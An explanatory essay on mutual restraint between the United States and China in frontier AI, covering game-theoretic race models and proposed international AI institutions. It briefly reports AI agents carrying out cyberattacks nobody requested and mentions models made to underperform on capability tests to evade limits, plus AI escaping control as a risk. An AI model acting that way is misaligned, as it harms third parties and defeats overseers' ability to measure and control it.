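# Mutual restraint between the leading AI states: the task that proposed AI institutions leave out

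## What mutual restraint is, and what it is not

Mutual restraint means that each of two or more rivals limits its own AI development on condition that the others do the same. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China had joined an international body tasked with getting them to slow down AI development together. The best-known designs for international AI institutions, four models that Ho and co-authors set out in 2023, deal mainly with other work, such as studying risks and setting standards.

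The limits would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some of the people who build these systems have themselves argued for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the US company Anthropic, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents from Anthropic's rival OpenAI carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Others look further ahead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, warn that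 its premature arrival could lead to human extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse by malicious actors.

The United States and China are the states in question because the leading companies are American and their closest pursuers are Chinese. A smaller country that held back would hardly change when the most capable systems arrive. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. With so short a lead, the United States could not slow down alone for years and stay ahead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so international coordination is probably necessary. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development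 and campaigns for a slower pace. Scher and colleagues reach a similar position, and build their draft international agreement around a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

### The parts of the definition

Under mutual restraint, each party accepts a limit on its own development on the condition that its rival keeps one too, and each knows of the other's limit.

The limit can take several forms. In a slowdown, development continues at an agreed lower pace. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a slowdown that the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 would delay superintelligence to 2040, in part by slowing research. In a pause, development of more capable systems stops for a time while existing systems stay in use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a simple way to impose a pause within one country. The government would require companies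 to use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers, which would leave none for training new ones. Such a pause would still allow a little progress. Engineers could find ways to run the existing models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data early and keep it for later.

A capability ceiling limits what AI systems may be able to do, and testing them shows whether they stay under it. A compute cap limits the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, often measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. A company could evade a ceiling by deliberately making its models underperform on the tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. A compute cap does not need such tests, but it becomes less restrictive as researchers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

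Real proposals mix these forms. Scher and colleagues would cap the compute used in training and restrict dangerous research, but let people keep using today's AI. The same limit also affects companies differently. A capability ceiling at the level of the best American model would act as a pause for the company that built it, but would not begin to constrain a Chinese company for some months.

The second part, the condition, separates mutual restraint from plain caution. Each side may be tempted to let the other hold back alone, and the condition removes that option. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, comes close to mutual restraint in one of its proposals. The United States would first set a limit on risk that it could meet without Chinese cooperation. It could then respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and relax the limit if China sped up. Only the American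 limit would be conditional under this proposal. The restraint would become mutual once China tied a limit of its own to what American companies did.

As for the third part, a condition can only depend on what the parties can see. If China slowed its training in secret, the United States would carry on as before, and China would gain nothing by holding back. Nor can either side know from a promise alone that the other is keeping it. In his call for coordination with authoritarian governments, Amodei singles out the difficulty of verification, which means checking that another party keeps an agreement.

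### Measures that resemble it

Several other measures described as AI cooperation or AI control are easily mistaken for mutual restraint. The most similar are safety standards, which prescribe how to build AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a US law that would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have government agencies or licensed outside testers examine the models. A developer that met the standard could go as fast as it liked, and two countries could adopt identical standards and keep racing. Standards can limit speed if a government may block a model that fails, a power Amodei also wants, because a strict enough test would slow development. But such a US law would bind American companies whatever China did, so the restraint would not be mutual.

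Non-proliferation limits who else may build frontier AI. The clearest example is US export controls, which aim to keep Chinese developers from getting the best AI chips, the specialised processors needed for frontier training. The controls cost American firms some sales, but they restrict China's AI development, not America's. In November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who counted new US chip curbs among the strains on relations between the two countries. Amodei wants to combine the two approaches, seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line" on export controls.

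Crisis communication covers what the parties tell each other after an accident. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. In statements reprinted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments committed to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither committed to build anything more slowly. The channel could still help a later agreement, since two governments that limit each other will need a quick way to clear up a false alarm.

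The two presidents have also agreed on something that looks more like a reciprocal limit. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This applies to both sides, but it limits only the use of AI in one field, so either country could comply fully and still train more capable systems.

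### When one company holds back alone

Unilateral restraint means that one company or state limits itself whatever its rivals do. For example, on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a large body of data. Amodei wanted the time to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its makers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that customers would keep access to the current models and that Anthropic was moving more than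 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland reported that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and added that the true figure is probably a little higher. The delay holds up one training run while the company's other research continues.

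Anthropic's second step may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help with AI research. If the practice lasted throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates do not confirm each other, since both rely on one forecasting model, and the AI Futures Project has long argued for stronger measures. Still, the true delays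 would have to be several times longer than estimated for either wait to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September essay.

Anthropic, a leading developer, publicly postponed a major training run without losing its investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. But a share price measures expected profit, and a government deciding whether to slow down also has to consider its military position. Anthropic chose the length of the delay by itself and can start training in January whether or not anyone has followed. Its American rivals were free to continue, so the race between the two countries went on. Amodei rules out a full stop, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. His willingness to hold back alone therefore ends at the point where a slowdown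 would begin to put the United States' lead at risk, and an agreement between states would have to start there.

The announcement also gave outsiders little to check. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. Anthropic operates in a country with a free press, and its chief executive had explained his reasons at length. American and Chinese officials trying to judge a slowdown in each other's country would have much less to go on.

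Two parties can hold back at the same time without practising mutual restraint. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the company's work on stronger safeguards to the attack by its agents and to early signs that its Astra model might reach a critical level of skill in cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic each acted on their own view of the danger, and either could have changed its mind without breaking a promise to the other.

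Unilateral restraint can still help bring about mutual restraint. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was set on racing, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slower American frontier might also slow China directly, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or distil (use as teachers for their own models). This effect would shrink as China came to depend less on American progress.

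### Function, agreement and institution

A function is a task that somebody has to carry out. An agreement is a set of promises. An institution is a standing body with staff, a budget and rules of procedure. Someone can propose one of these without proposing the others, which is easy to miss because the three often come together.

In nuclear arms control, the institution came before the agreement. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, followed in 1968 and gave the agency the job of checking that those countries did not divert nuclear material to weapons. For AI, the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 but announced no standing body to go with it. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that contains actual limits, but no state has signed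 it.

Mutual restraint requires somebody to define the limit, check that both sides keep it, respond to breaches, keep the terms acceptable to both, and decide when the limit ends. The two governments could do some of these jobs themselves, through their intelligence services and diplomats, and might leave the rest to a joint body. An international institute could meet every year and publish excellent reports on AI risk without doing any of these jobs. Two presidents could also sign a promise to slow down without putting anyone in charge of checking it.

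## Why rivals keep racing when both might gain from slowing down

An unverified promise to slow down could still hold as long as neither side would gain by breaking it. Whether the United States or China would gain depends on what each expects from racing and from holding back, and on what each believes the other will do. Political scientists studied this kind of problem during the Cold War, mostly with games in which two players each choose between two actions.

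### Coordination and collaboration

Stein's *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) distinguishes two reasons why self-interested states might give up deciding alone. In a coordination problem, they all want to avoid the same bad outcome, and more than one rule would let them do so. Two drivers approaching a crossing both want to avoid a crash, and it matters little which one the traffic light stops first. A driver who runs the light is immediately in danger, so the rule needs little enforcement. The parties may argue over which rule to adopt, as governments do when they divide up radio frequencies, but once they adopt one, nobody gains by leaving it.

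In a collaboration problem, everyone gains if all hold back, but each gains more by breaking the rule while the others keep it. Companies in a price cartel face this problem, since each could win customers by quietly undercutting the rest. Stein argued that collaboration therefore needs ways to watch for cheating and make sure the parties comply, so he expected it to produce more formal institutions than coordination does.

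Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating every failure to cooperate as a collaboration problem. He showed that coordination and collaboration problems have different consequences for how formal an institution has to be, how stable it is and how easily it adapts. If governments negotiating over AI mistook a collaboration problem for a coordination problem, they would sign an agreement too weak to last. If they made the opposite mistake, they might give up on an agreement because they thought it impossible to enforce.

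### When racing always pays

The standard model of a collaboration problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to hold back or race. Each gives 4 to breakout (racing ahead while the rival holds back), 3 to mutual restraint, 2 to mutual racing and 1 to being overtaken. In each cell of the table, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese.

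| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for China, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if both had held back.

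Trust does not solve this problem, because an American government that was certain of China's restraint would still do better by racing. An institution would have to change the payoffs, which is what enforcement means here. If a breach brought a penalty worth 1.5, for example, breakout would yield only 2.5, and each side would prefer to keep an agreement that the other was keeping. No higher authority exists to impose the penalty, so the two states would have to impose it on each other.

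*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes a 2024 passage on superintelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that a delay of months might leave them behind permanently. Any arms control agreement would then be unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other would do the same.

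### What repetition can and cannot do

States deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats risks retaliation. Suppose the game repeats with no known end, and each side holds back until the other races, then races forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let T be the payoff from breakout, C the payoff from mutual restraint and R the payoff from mutual racing. The discount factor, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It is low if leaders are impatient or doubt there will be a next round.

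Keeping the agreement yields C in every round, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it yields T once and R ever after, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the numbers in the table, this threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or one half. At that value, the payoffs from keeping the agreement (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …) and from breaking it (4 + 1 + 0.5 + …) both add up to 6. More patient governments would keep the agreement without an outside body having to punish anyone.

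The threat works only if the cheated side can still race in the next round. Suppose a breakout has probability b of settling the contest, so that the winner collects 4 in every later round. The discount factor must then be at least (T − C)/(T − R) divided by (1 − b). If b is one quarter, the minimum rises from one half to two thirds. If b is one half or more, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint. This formalizes Aschenbrenner's worry, and it makes the probability that a single breakout settles the contest one of the most important unknowns in the subject.

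Stein doubted that repetition would sustain cooperation between states even in more ordinary matters. States can disappear, so their leaders do not treat the game as endless, and the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation prevents cooperation unless the parties have an agreement. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, suggested a partial remedy of breaking one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has done its part before it risks more. If both countries tightened a limit on AI in steps, each would risk a smaller loss than in a sudden halt, as long as neither could win the whole contest by cheating during one step.

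### When each side races out of fear

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would like to exploit the other. Rivals may also race when neither wants to exploit the other. Jervis modeled this on Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave does better by leaving too. In the AI version, mutual restraint is worth 4 for each state, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 1.

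| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The best choice now depends on what the other side does. Let p be the probability that China will hold back, as the United States estimates it. Holding back gives the United States an average payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good when p is one half or more, and the same is true for China. Once both hold back, neither gains by returning to racing, so the stag hunt meets the definition of a coordination problem. But both can also keep racing, since neither gains by being the only one to stop.

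The parties need an institution here to give them assurance, meaning good evidence that the other side is holding back and intends to keep doing so. Stein mentioned "assurance regimes" of this kind in a note and gave extradition treaties as an example. Jervis thought that inspections could provide much of this assurance. They cannot guarantee that a rival will not turn aggressive later, but they relieve immediate worries and warn of trouble.

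The worse it would be to hold back alone, the more assurance each side needs. If that outcome were worth −7 instead of 1, each side would have to be 90 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Jervis made the same point with a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day. He may well chase the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his companions. The debate over the hydrogen bomb depended on a similar judgement. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought one would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

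States also frighten each other without meaning to. Jervis's article describes the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy put German colonies and trade at Britain's mercy. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes something similar in AI. American officials restricted access to the most capable US models partly because they suspected that Chinese users would attack American infrastructure with them. China's leaders feared that the United States could use China's best models to attack Chinese networks, and China was moving towards closing those models off.

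Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, without considering the possibility that neither country would.

### Which game fits AI

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple test for whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, D the harm from an AI that escapes control, and q the probability that the winner's AI escapes. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D). A side that believes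 the risk is that high does not want to race against a rival that is holding back, so the game is a stag hunt. If the risk is lower, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The threshold can be quite low. By the essay's calculation, a 10 per cent risk is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Hunter Ash, an online commentator quoted in the essay, had argued that deterrence could work only if the risk were well above 50 per cent. He reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate. According to the essay, however, 50 per cent is the right threshold only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good.

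Ash's worry still applies in the stag hunt. In the essay's payoffs, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, each side needs to be about 44 per cent sure that the other will hold back. If the risk is 12 per cent, just above the threshold, each needs to be about 81 per cent sure. Two governments could therefore both prefer a pause and still fail to reach one because their inspectors could not make them confident enough.

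Both governments also have to roughly agree on how large the risk is, and nobody can measure it. If one government thinks the risk is negligible, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and would race whatever its rival did, while its rival is in a stag hunt and would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Stein considered mixed cases like this. An agreement then has to restrain the first government and assure the second that the restraint is real.

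### What formal models of AI races found

Most models of AI races leave out agreements and focus on how much safety competitors will sacrifice for speed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level. If the AI isn't safe, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between the teams.

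In this model, more enmity always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. For two teams with the highest enmity, 1, and a maximum capability of 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a zero probability of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The probability rises to 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows only its own capability does so only if it is weak. With five teams instead of two, the risk is 60 per cent even if no team knows any capability.

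The finding seems awkward for anyone who wants the United States and China to inspect each other. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) traced part of it to the assumption that the state with the higher score always wins. They modelled two states developing a dangerous military technology, with a parameter called decisiveness that sets how much luck affects who wins. A state that leads by half a point wins about 62 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99 per cent when it is 10.

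More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly raises the chance of winning. When capabilities are public knowledge, states that are far apart compete less, but states that are close together cut back sharply on safety. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reached about 6, and more dangerous after that. They illustrate the danger with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that revealed a close race in October 1957. The United States hurried to launch its own within four months.

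In both models the competitors choose once, and neither can offer to stop if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh added that option in two papers about competing firms, which they think may also apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never start again. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in the stag hunt. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain. But faster news is not always better, because it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

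Pauses are reversible in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, expressed as a fraction of their top speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The model produces three patterns, depending on the effective hazard, which summarises the danger of racing as a single constant rate:

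- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a permanent slowdown to the pace of safety research.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and slowing down are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, slowing down is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, where both firms would be better off slowing down together. If the leader briefly slows down alone, against a rival that never will, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That loss of only about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

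Two further results bear on an agreement between states. First, each firm may see its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases its model. In the middle range of danger, a slowdown then lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead. Second, if AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader may keep racing forever, because it would lose more than it gained by waiting for safety to catch up.

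Transparency has different effects in different models because the competitors have different choices. If all they can do is cut corners, learning that the race is close makes them cut more. If each can stop on condition that the other stops, each has to be able to see what the other is doing. This suggests that governments should agree on a limit before they open their AI programmes to each other, or at the same time.

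All these models are simplified, and none of them bases its numbers on data from an actual AI race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most tasks. In the model, once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. So the fact that companies or countries are racing does not prove that they think the prize is worth the risk.

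### Is China running the same race?

In the tables, the two countries are equals that want the same thing. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology analyst Selina Xu disputed this in *The New York Times* in August 2025, arguing that American companies were fixated on AGI while China was much more interested in using existing AI. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, published the same month, fits their description. It set targets of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI applications by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

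But a government can pursue both aims, and Chinese companies do not all share the state's priorities. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of building superintelligence. A race also does not require both sides to want superintelligence. The fears that MacCarthy describes are about cyberattacks using models that both countries already have or will have soon.

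A country can even race against a rival that is hardly competing. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965. An American government that overestimated China's interest in superintelligence could make the same mistake, and by racing it might persuade China to race too.

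If Schmidt and Xu are right, China would give up little by agreeing to a limit at the frontier, and might need only assurance that the United States was keeping to it. But if China had not planned to go much further anyway, American negotiators would ask what they were getting in return for slowing down.

### Would both sides rather slow down?

Both tables also assume that each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. Some heads of AI companies have said they prefer it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither man speaks for a government, and several groups reject the view that mutual restraint is better than mutual racing.

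Some people doubt the danger. In July 2026 Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, had criticised the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China pause. They dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, but by the essay's arithmetic a risk of 10 per cent or less may be enough to justify a pause. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and Xi Jinping has mentioned the loss of control over AI. This will not persuade anyone who thinks the risk is close to zero, and an agreement depends on the views of the two governments.

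A leader that expects to win may also prefer the race. According to the essay, if the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing, or if one side is the clear favourite, a low risk of catastrophe can produce deadlock, a game in which a side prefers both racing to both pausing. Suppose the United States had an 80 per cent chance of winning, losing was as bad as winning was good, and catastrophe was nine times as bad as losing. It would then prefer mutual racing as long as the risk of catastrophe stayed below about 6 per cent. No institution could arrange mutual restraint in that case, because the two sides would have no common interest in it.

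Others do not want to wait for the benefits. One reader of the essay pointed out that getting superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. The author replied that most people in government do not take life extension into account. Semafor's columnist argued more broadly that even if frontier development stopped, existing AI could support years of innovation and growth once the world had built enough data centres. If so, a pause would delay fewer benefits, but people who would have gained from more capable systems would still have to wait.

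Another objection, which Fudenberg and Koh cite from Doctorow and Horowitz, is that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the companies that already lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare, so measures that reduce the risk of disaster may also concentrate power in the way these critics fear. But racing can concentrate power too. In Aschenbrenner's account, the winner would gain a lasting economic and military lead over everyone else. *Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits to the racer and underestimate the risks.

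Even a slowdown that both governments preferred might not suit everyone. Stein observed that cooperation that frees the players from their dilemma can harm people outside the game. Collusion between companies in an oligopoly, for example, benefits them at their customers' expense. The two tables count only American and Chinese payoffs, leaving out the other countries and smaller developers that would have to live with any limit the two governments agreed on.

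## What the four proposed institutions would do, and where each stops

Whichever game fits the race, the United States and China would need either a penalty that removes the reward for breakout or good evidence that the other side is holding back. Neither country can supply these alone, and governments have often set up international institutions to provide such things. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known survey of what institutions could do for AI. Its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities in North America and Britain. At least two of them knew the theory of races well. Duncan Snidal had written the 1985 article that separates coordination problems from prisoner's dilemmas, and Robert Trager had co-written the study of technology races that used the example of Sputnik.

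Ho and colleagues list eight functions before asking which bodies might carry them out. Four concern technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and trained models. In a table, they assess whether each function would serve four objectives.

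| Function | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonising regulation | Ensuring safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Building consensus | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Developing frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distributing AI and enabling access | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Setting norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
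| Supporting implementation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitoring compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Controlling inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

Racing falls under the last column of the table. The authors explain that AI's geopolitical benefits may make states reluctant to regulate it, and that arguments about national competitiveness may grow stronger as AI improves. For this problem, the column has an unqualified "Yes" beside monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. But it has "No" beside setting norms and standards, the only listed function that consists of writing rules, so the rules to be monitored would have to come from somewhere else. The authors write that the world may eventually need international agreements on geopolitical risks, with institutions to monitor them where feasible, but they do not assign anyone to make those agreements.

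Controlling inputs could amount to mutual restraint if two rivals placed their own chips under a common limit. But the table's existing example is the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands apply to China, which restrict only one of the rivals. None of the four institutions the paper then describes has input control as a separate task. Their descriptions mention computing power mainly as a reward that countries might get for joining.

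### The Commission on Frontier AI

The Commission on Frontier AI would be an intergovernmental panel of experts that works out a common scientific position on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. It is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a similar panel for biodiversity, and the Scientific Assessment Panel that studies the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals.

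Such a body could reduce racing by changing what governments believe. If a panel trusted by both governments estimated that the risk of catastrophe was above the previous section's threshold (10 per cent in the worked example), its estimate could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

The Commission could do no more after that. Before holding back, each government would still need evidence of what the other is going to do, and a report on AI would not contain it. If the Commission adopted the IPCC's aim of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", as Ho and colleagues suggest, it also could not propose a limit for the two governments to agree on. Ho and colleagues' precedents work alongside treaties. In the Montreal Protocol, governments promised each other to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and the ozone panel advises them on the science. The IPCC assesses climate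 research, while governments negotiate emissions targets in separate talks.

The Commission might also fail to produce the shared belief. For the IPCC's most recent assessment at the time, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. In *International AI Institutions*, an Institute for Law & AI review of proposals, Maas and Villalobos (2023) report the related criticism that AI had nothing comparable to the almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments that preceded the IPCC. Politics is a further difficulty. Wide geographic representation would make the panel more legitimate, but Ho and colleagues warn that it might make scientific agreement harder.

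### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

Of the four bodies, the Advanced AI Governance Organization would come closest to regulating AI development. It would set international standards for the most advanced systems, help countries apply those standards, and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

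The monitoring could be more or less intrusive. Countries might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation might check that each country had adopted suitable regulations and was enforcing them, as ICAO and FATF do. Or it might find and inspect large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect stricter monitoring to be harder to agree on.

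Inspections of data centres are a promising way to reduce racing, because they could supply the assurance that players in a stag hunt lack. If the American government could see what China's largest computers were doing, it would have better grounds for believing that China was holding back. The paper points out that frontier training needs so much computing power that large efforts may be easy to track, and that automated monitoring might let inspectors examine a training run closely without learning its secrets.

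The inspectors would still need a limit to check against, and the organisation's standards, which are meant to prevent accidents and misuse, would not contain one. A company could meet every standard and still train its next model as soon as it had the chips, and so could its Chinese competitor. Ho and colleagues discuss agreements that govern AI development by states, such as arms control treaties, only as a "more distant case". They write that states would be reluctant to join for fear that others would cheat in secret or that inspectors would carry secrets to an adversary. They also warn that negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. These are difficulties in joining and checking a treaty whose terms somebody else has already drafted.

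Monitoring AI development without also limiting it could even do harm, because competitors may cut more corners on safety once they learn from inspections that the race is close.

The organisation would struggle even with its ordinary work, because international standard-setting is slow and a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later. A small group of frontier states could decide faster than a large membership, but might find it harder to bring in other states.

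### The Frontier AI Collaborative

A Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and gives its members access. One purpose is development aid. Ho and colleagues compare the Collaborative with Gavi, which brings vaccines to poor countries, and with the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The other purpose, which they call more speculative, is to reduce racing. The Collaborative could offer its technology as a reward to countries that join governance regimes, including agreements to "restrict military AI development". It could also form a neutral coalition with powerful AI of its own, so that falling behind in the race would harm a country less.

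Rewards of this kind suit countries that cannot build frontier AI. Maas and Villalobos's review describes Stafford and Trager's argument that a leader and hopeless laggards can both gain if the leader shares its technology and the laggards stop competing. But China is so close behind the United States that the offer of a slightly better model would hardly persuade it to give up its own programme. The United States, already ahead, would want something else in exchange.

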